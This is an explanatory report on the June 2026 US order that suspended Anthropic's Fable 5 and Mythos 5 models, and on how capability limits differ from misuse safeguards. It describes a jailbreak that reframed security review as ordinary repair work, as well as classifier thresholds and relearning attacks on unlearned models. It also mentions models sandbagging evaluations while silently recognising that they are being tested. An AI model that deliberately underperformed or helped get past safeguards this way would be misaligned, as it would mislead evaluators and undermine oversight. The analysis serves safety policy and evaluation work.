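# Unclear government demands for AI model safety: capability limits, misuse safeguards, weight security and insider risk

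## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and four things it could have meant

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed government approval before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) described this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

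Officials cited national security and wanted a fix, but it is much less clear what they wanted Anthropic to fix. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had to work out the problem from phone calls and from a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the order.

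A demand here means any order, request or condition by which a government asks a developer to change a model, its protections or access to it. Such a demand can have four different aims. Officials may want a less capable model. They may accept the model's capabilities but want better safeguards against deliberate misuse. They may fear that a foreign intelligence service will steal the model's files, or that an employee will take them. A company can thoroughly address any one of these concerns without reducing the other three.

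### One model, two products

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers, and everything the model has learned is stored in them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without its maker's consent.

Users of Claude never receive its weights. Anthropic keeps the weights on computers that it or its cloud partners operate, and serves the model over the internet, through a chat app or an interface that lets customers' own software send requests. The model produces its answer on those computers, and only the answer is sent back. This lets Anthropic put checks on both the request and the answer, and turn a model off worldwide in a single evening. A developer that has published its weights for download can do neither to the copies other people already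 have.

The checks are one kind of misuse safeguard, a measure that keeps users from getting harmful help the model could give. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. The same happened with requests that looked like distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover of either kind. It also trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and kept traffic for 30 days so staff could look for patterns of misuse.

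A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its misuse safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour that the developer meant to block, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. The behaviour that a narrow jailbreak unlocks may be nearly harmless, because developers set their classifiers to block many innocent requests as a margin of safety. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a programme that pays people for the flaws they find) without producing a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic conceded at the time that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks for good.

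Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do, and repair them. Glasswing had begun in April with an earlier version of the model and 12 launch partners. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June. Fable was available to the general public, so anyone who could remove its safeguards in those areas would have Mythos.

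### From release to return

In the days after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the model's safeguards while testing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

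Accounts differ on what the administration asked Anthropic to do on Friday 12 June. Herrera and Nolan report that it told the company to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has given much the same version, adding that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm giving it ninety minutes to take both models down, with no detail beyond the words "national security threat". Only the first version gives engineers a problem to work on. Both may be true of different calls that day, since officials had been talking to the company for hours.

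The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Both models were unavailable by about 10 pm, but Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Anthropic did not think the jailbreak was serious. Its staff tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tried could produce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, but its claim is specific and others can repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask. Administration officials still maintained that the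 jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody from the White House raised this in their talks about the order. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. None of this is firmly established, but if these concerns were part of the motive, a better classifier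 on Fable would not have addressed them, because the organisations were using Mythos with Anthropic's permission.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios, in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and Wingrove and Metz had seen the clearance letter but found it unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. It had also made the government several promises about its future conduct, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced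 AI models*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in August that the two sides had negotiated all this outside public view, and warned that even justified interventions can do wider harm when the standards behind them are opaque or ad hoc.

### Who does what in Washington

Several government bodies had a part in the episode, and they do very different work.

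The Commerce Department's *Bureau of Industry and Security* runs the US export control system, under which a company needs a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The rules also apply inside the country, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and it is how an export rule came to bind engineers in San Francisco. An export licence is essentially permission for someone to receive something. It can carry conditions, but it is poorly suited to telling a developer what to change in a product, which probably explains part of the confusion in June.

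The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also part of the Commerce Department, but it is a testing body. It is within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It examined Fable's safeguards during the June talks. After an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use the term "super intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

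The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, collects foreign signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and defends the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its AI unit, the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, has a remit that includes protecting models and training data from attack and theft. Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump gave the agency another job in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and a clause in the order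 rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. Commerce used its separate export powers instead.

A developer that hears the government is worried about its model would therefore do well to ask which part of the government. An export official thinks first about who ends up with the technology. CAISI's testers are more likely to ask what a determined user can get out of the model, and people at the NSA have professional reasons to think about theft and raw hacking ability.

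### Four kinds of demand

These worries sort into four kinds, according to what the developer has to change and whom the change is meant to stop.

| Kind of demand | What the developer changes | Whom it protects against | Example of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | The model itself, so that it can do less even with every outer protection gone | Anyone who manages to run the model, including a thief | Training a version that lacks advanced hacking skill |
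| Misuse safeguard | The barriers between the model and its users | Users who want harmful help | A classifier that blocks requests for attack code |
| Weight security | The protection of the files that hold the weights | Outsiders who try to steal or copy the model | Encrypting the weights and keeping them on fewer machines |
| Insider-risk control | What staff and contractors can reach, and what they can do alone | People with authorised access | Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights |

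The table leaves out model conduct, meaning what a model does on its own initiative rather than what users get it to do. Anthropic assessed this separately before the launch and found a low level of misbehaviour in Mythos 5, about the same as in Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 shows how a model can meet one kind of demand and fail another. On the day of its release, the evidence on whether ordinary users could get its help with a cyberattack was reassuring. In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade them. An outside partner found that it complied with none of their harmful one-message requests, even when the testers added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But what the model could do without its outer protections is a question about Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's own description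 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. If the demand was for a capability limit, Fable 5 failed it on the day it came out, and no improvement to its classifiers could have changed that.

The official would have learned nothing about theft from either answer. The classifiers are separate systems that run alongside the model, so a thief who copied only the weights would leave them behind. They also would not apply to an employee with permission to use the model without them.

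The choice between these readings also affects which users are worse off. Anthropic trained its new classifier in about two weeks, but as a result Fable 5 now refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding. A capability limit would have meant altering the model that both products share. The Glasswing defenders, who had Mythos 5 because it is good at finding vulnerabilities, would then have lost some of that ability too, unless Anthropic kept an unaltered model for them.

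## Capability limits: making the model itself less able

Whether Anthropic could have altered the shared model depends on how developers remove an ability from a model and how anyone can tell that it is gone. People easily mistake a blocked ability for a missing one. Fable 5 had cyber capabilities, but its users mostly couldn't reach them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* both made this mistake in their headlines, though the Bloomberg Government article correctly explained that guardrails would stop Fable 5 from doing cybersecurity tasks.

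### The removal test

A capability limit has to hold even with every outer protection gone. A developer can test for one by switching off the classifiers and any other checks around the model, using a version that does not refuse, and working hard to get its best performance. If the dangerous ability is still there, the developer has built a safeguard rather than a capability limit.

Anthropic already does much of this. Its *System Card* (2026), which documents test results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports cyber scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off, because the company wanted to measure the underlying model. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards a full attack it completes. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 steps. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test.

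The hard part is elicitation, the testers' term for getting the best performance out of a model. A model that stops early or misreads the instructions will look less able than it is. In a second run of ExploitBench, the testing software prompted Mythos 5 to continue whenever it stopped short of its 300 turns, and its average rose to 10.75. The gain was small, but testers could only find that out by doing the second run.

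A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with the safeguards against harmful answers removed. Even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions, though it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5. Sandbagging is a concern with these models because Mythos 5 often recognises that it is in a test and does not always put this into words.

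A single high score on a capability test shows that the model has the ability. A low score is much weaker evidence, because the model might lack the ability, the testers might have prompted it badly, or the model might have held back. The best available check is to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it a little further on examples of the task, because this tends to bring out an ability that was already there.

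But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and with enough of it almost any model would fail the test. The test therefore needs a limit on the amount of fine-tuning. It is sensible to compare the altered model with one that never learned the subject. If the altered model relearns the subject about as slowly as the other model learns it, the ability is gone for practical purposes. If it relearns much faster, the ability was only hidden.

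### Filtering the training data

The most reliable method so far is to keep the relevant material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim was to keep the models ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. A keyword list first flagged every document containing at least two suspect terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8 to 9% of the total. The lighter version, used for the last stage of training, added a small classifier to identify the harmless ones and keep them.

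The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dual-use biology, and scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer on its own. Their general knowledge was not measurably worse. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing material for 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted the attack throughout, whereas protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

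The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data would be the main obstacle, since the biology dataset they borrowed is part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also far weaker than commercial ones, and passing a multiple-choice biology exam is very different from making a weapon.

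A different weakness matters more for cybersecurity. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason about supplied text. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the passage this way, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

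In later experiments, Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with ordinary models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

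Filters make mistakes, however, and a model can learn a good deal from a few missed documents. To limit this, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and trained the model so that labelled examples of that subject changed only that part. What the model learned from unlabelled examples mostly ended up there too. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, which took about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. In principle, a developer could keep a copy with the reserved part intact for vetted users, but that copy would need guarding.

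Commercial practice seems to be well behind this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms for later. Anthropic's system card mentions filtering only in general terms. Filtering also has to happen before or during training, so a government that wants it applied to a finished model is asking for a new model.

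### Unlearning after training

If a model already exists, the developer can instead use unlearning, which means training it further so that it loses knowledge of one subject and keeps the rest. A widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

It works well until somebody fine-tunes the model. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text it took to bring a model back to the level of one that had never lost the subject:

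| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 92 million |

RMU had mostly hidden the biology rather than removed it, judged against a model that never learned the subject. The gap between unlearned and filtered models varies between experiments. Rathi and Radford found that their unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than the token-filtered one, but only 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered one. They also found that unlearning loses strength faster than filtering as models grow, which makes it less promising for a model the size of Mythos.

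*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability. In 2024, Deeb and Roger split the forgotten facts into two groups and retrained the model on one. If the model also recovered the other group, those facts must still have been in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the recovery rate as more than 88% and proposes a new method that holds up markedly better on a test of cybersecurity knowledge.

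*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) made further progress. Its models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and were then retrained on a tenth of that material. A new way of updating the weights reduced how much they recovered with every unlearning method tried, and with one method the model stayed close to a model that had never seen the data. But the attack was small, and the test measured whether the model could reproduce particular answers. I would not want an official to accept unlearning as proof of a capability limit yet, though a result that held up under thorough attack could change that.

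### A weaker model, or no release

A developer can also train a smaller model or stop training sooner. This surely works, but it removes useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Anthropic has tried to be more selective. ITPro reported that the company told customers in April it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber abilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that model was ahead of its predecessor overall and about level with it on cyber tasks. Those results are consistent with a modest success, but nobody outside the company can say how the model would have scored without those efforts.

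Withholding a model from general release doesn't change its weights, so a thief would get the same model. Only a decision not to train it would pass the removal test. Anthropic kept the first Mythos model from general release in April, and its safety policies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger precautions. In biology and chemistry, the higher threshold is a model that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but said this was much less clear than with earlier models.

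### Finding flaws and repairing them

Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology, which has a body of specialist facts that a developer can try to leave out. Finding a flaw in software mostly takes the same skills as good programming: reading code closely and noticing what its author missed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) lists code comprehension, tireless parallel search and tool use as properties that help both attackers and defenders. The model is also usually given the code under attack, which is close to the case where filtering failed because the relevant text was supplied to the model.

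Repairing a flaw requires attack skills at several steps. The defender has to find the flaw, work out how an attacker could trigger it, change the code, and then attack the changed code to test the repair. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system built around that last step, and warns that the mechanism for exposing an incomplete patch can also produce working demonstrations of the flaw. Patches can also help attackers. ExploitBench gives the model the official patch, which shows where the weakness was.

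A model that could patch but not attack would probably patch badly. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, though the rounds came from continuing sessions and so were not independent trials. In one round, the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in.

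Exploiting a flaw, meaning turning it into a working attack, looks more separable. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and its scores in the system card trail those of Mythos 5 very unevenly:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes a program, without clues | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Build a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

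Mythos 5 is the better model in general, which makes the comparison less clear. Claude Opus 5, released in July, allows a clearer one because it is close to Fable 5 in overall ability and Anthropic again left out cyber training. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of the no-clues tests, almost the same as Mythos 5, but developed a full exploit for only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributes the improvement in cyber skill to the model becoming more capable in general.

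This result covers only one developer's family of models, and there were still four full exploits. Still, it suggests that developers may be able to meet a demand for a model that is worse at exploiting flaws without weakening it too much in other ways. Demanding a model that cannot find flaws is much closer to demanding one that cannot program well. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find flaws.

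### Absolute capability and added capability

The removal test measures absolute capability, meaning what the model can do. Many people think regulators should care only about added capability, the gain over what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic used a version of this argument in June when it pointed out that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. "Capability gain" is also the first criterion in Anthropic's proposed scale for scoring jailbreak severity.

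According to this argument, restricting a model makes people safer only if it denies attackers help they can't get elsewhere. If another model is just as helpful, attackers will use that one, while defenders and ordinary customers lose a product. On this view, officials should consider only how much more the new model helps attackers than the best alternative does.

I find this persuasive for the June jailbreak, but less so as a general rule, because the alternatives keep improving. When Opus 5 went on general sale, Mythos 5 lost most of its advantage at finding flaws, although it had not become less capable. A rule based on the gain over the alternatives would have become less strict without anyone changing it, partly because of the developer's own release. Several companies could also increase capabilities a great deal in small steps, none of which added much to what the others already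 offered.

Someone who favours the gain would reply that this is the right result, since restricting Mythos achieves little once other models with the same skills are widely available. That is true if anyone can download those models' weights. But if the only alternative is another hosted model, a government could restrict both, so it matters a lot which alternatives count.

What counts as the same help also matters. Anthropic had pairs of one biologist and one AI specialist use Mythos 5 to design a defence against a crop disease. They took 16 hours to do work that expert graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. The gain was mostly time, which would be missed by a test that only measured whether another source could eventually produce the same answer. In a separate chemical weapons trial, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model, so the results show a gain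 over web search but provide little evidence about the gain over a rival's chatbot.

An absolute limit, however, becomes outdated. A ceiling set at the level of today's best model will make little sense once free models pass it. But a thief would still obtain the model's absolute capability, and a developer can measure that without first deciding whose products to compare it with. The gain over other products is better for judging whether a restriction is justified.

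### Two hard cases

Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and gives attackers nothing extra, because Opus 4.8 takes over flagged requests. To the user, this looks much like a capability limit. It does limit capability for any request that is actually handed over, because Opus 4.8 cannot give help beyond its own abilities.

Under the removal test, however, the arrangement is a misuse safeguard, because removing the classifiers also removes the handover and leaves Mythos 5. Its ceiling holds only as long as the classifiers detect the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology handovers by about 85%, and after July the blocked biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Both changes gave users more help with biology without requiring a more capable Fable, which fits a misuse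 safeguard.

The harder case is the limit Anthropic also placed at launch on Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in the system card that describes it. The same model would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic named three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" that shift the model's internal activity as it runs, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

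Changing the prompt is a measure outside the model. Steering changes the model's internal computation while it runs but leaves the stored weights as they were. Fine-tuning does involve weights, so its classification depends on how Anthropic applied it. If the changed weights were an attachment that the system used only for flagged requests, removing it would restore the full model, and the measure was a safeguard. If Anthropic had instead built the change permanently into every copy, it would be a candidate for a capability limit, but it would also have to survive retraining, and past results with unlearning give little reason to expect that. Since the limits applied only to certain requests, I would class the whole scheme as a safeguard.

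But the safeguard could have misled outsiders testing Fable 5's skill at AI research, because they could have recorded a poor result without knowing that Anthropic had deliberately caused it. The effect is the same as sandbagging, except that the developer, rather than the model, holds back the performance.

Users objected strongly, and within two days Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible handover to Opus 4.8. It explained, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Some critics wanted the limit removed altogether. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a lab worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Both versions of the limit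 left Anthropic's own researchers with the full model, so neither would have met his objection.

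## Misuse safeguards: stopping users from getting harmful help

With a misuse safeguard, the model keeps the dangerous ability and the developer blocks users from reaching it. This is a weaker guarantee than a capability limit, because any safeguard can fail, but it is much more flexible. A developer can give a hospital's security team access while blocking everyone else, or change what is blocked next week if the current rules turn out to be wrong, without training a new model.

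### Five layers

Anthropic calls its approach "defence in depth". It does not expect any single barrier to hold, so it uses several layers, and an attacker who gets past one should run into another.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. It changes the weights but still fails the removal test, because someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, described another weakness in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He said that a model smart enough to think hard about a request is also smart enough for a user to trick. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so most of what separates them must be outside the model, although Stamos believed that Anthropic had retrained Fable to refuse offensive work.

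The next safeguard is a classifier, which is far simpler than the model it protects. This makes it harder for users to talk their way past, but its judgments are also cruder. To reduce false alarms in biology, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. It then produced new training examples from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous research questions.

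Some misuse only becomes visible across many requests that each look harmless. To find it, the developer has to store traffic and analyze it later. Anthropic lost goodwill with business customers over its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, and has since softened the rule, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*, its introduction to the next version of the model. Large customers will store the data on cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Until that system is available to them, eligible customers can use the model with no retention. If Anthropic learns of an attack a week late, it presumably has little data from those customers to search.

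A developer that finds misuse can suspend the account. This stops a careless attacker, but a determined one opens another. Anthropic says distillation campaigns already use thousands of fake accounts.

In the remaining layer, the developer vets users in advance and gives those it approves a version of the model with fewer blocks. It does this because a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, asks a model for much the same help as a criminal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the request. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to vetted users, and has since set up verification programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists.

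### The safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
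| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing known flaws | Allow it, and treat any block as a false alarm |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking its safety margin. In effect, a classifier scores how dangerous each request looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. If blocking started exactly where harm starts, harmful requests that looked slightly safer than they were could get through. Anthropic therefore starts blocking at a lower score, so that only requests that look clearly safe get an answer. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

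The margin affects how much a jailbreak matters, and Anthropic distinguishes three classes. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, which the classifier would normally block but which was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin and unlocks a specific behaviour that Anthropic wants to prevent. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity because the attacker gets little beyond that one behaviour. The third class is the universal jailbreak, which for hacking would more or less turn Fable into Mythos.

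An official who hears only that researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 can't tell which of these has happened. The line between low-risk and high-risk flaw-finding also moves whenever another company's model improves, which is a weakness of any standard based on added capability.

### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

A wide margin flags many harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, mainly because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that users send a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 99 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a good classifier.

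| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Answered | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier blocked about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would still leave about ten harmless requests blocked for every harmful one.

Now suppose the developer widens the margin, which catches half of the harmful requests that used to slip through but doubles the false alarms. Over two million requests, this stops one more harmful request and blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the one request could have led to. Blocking that many harmless requests is clearly unjustified if it only stops someone from getting help to find a common website bug, but may be justified if it stops someone from getting help to make a biological weapon. Anthropic reasoned along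 these lines when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

The example also overstates the protection a classifier gives, because it assumes each attacker tries only once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after ten blocked requests would reduce this to about 10%. But an ordinary programmer who sent a thousand requests would trigger ten false alarms on average and could easily lose their account too. Someone has to look at what the requests were for, which is one reason to keep the traffic. Real attempts are also not independent. A trick that works once will often work again, so it is more urgent to find the first success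 quickly.

### What Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed public account of the Amazon report. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

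Anthropic describes part of the output as code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. This is probably compatible with calling it a script for testing a patch, because running such a script on unpatched code also demonstrates the flaw, which security specialists call a proof of concept. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the model's ability to write such code seemed to be what alarmed the White House.

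When Anthropic repeated the tasks on other models, several found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. At least eight models produced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's less capable tiers. This is good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous in itself. But the tasks were easy, so the results don't show whether the technique would also have got a strong model to help with hard ones.

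Anthropic classed the finding as a minor jailbreak. That is mostly right by its own list, which has repairing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The label is harder to justify for the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic did call the behaviour a borderline case, which seems fairer than saying it was no jailbreak at all, as some of its defenders did.

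### The dispute over its seriousness

CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared users would jailbreak Fable 5 and reach the abilities that Anthropic itself had described as dangerous. Amazon's report convinced them that this was about to happen. They seem to have worried more about this than about Amazon's examples.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi relays a good version of this concern but rejects it. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, it hardly matters that nobody was hurt, because the bear still got out. Pointing out that weaker models can do the same tasks does not answer this concern.

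Fable 5 had more than one safeguard. Amazon's researchers got past the one for a single kind of request, and public accounts don't show that they could have got past the others. thezvi proposed an experiment that would help settle the matter. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique. The experiment would then compare the result with attempts using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If Fable 5 gave no advantage, officials would have had much less reason to worry about the technique.

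Many security professionals thought the evidence was already clear enough. Stamos organised an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June, and two days later Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported more than 100. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

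Their technical case depends on the difference between a proof of concept and a working attack. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for all the security bugs. Amazon had not claimed otherwise. Only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into complete, autonomous attacks. Stamos also told Hendrix that GPT-5.5 had no comparable classifier to get past, so anyone could just ask it. If so, Anthropic lost its product because researchers got past a safeguard that a competitor had never built. A government that reacts this way gives developers a reason to build fewer safeguards, or at least to say less about them.

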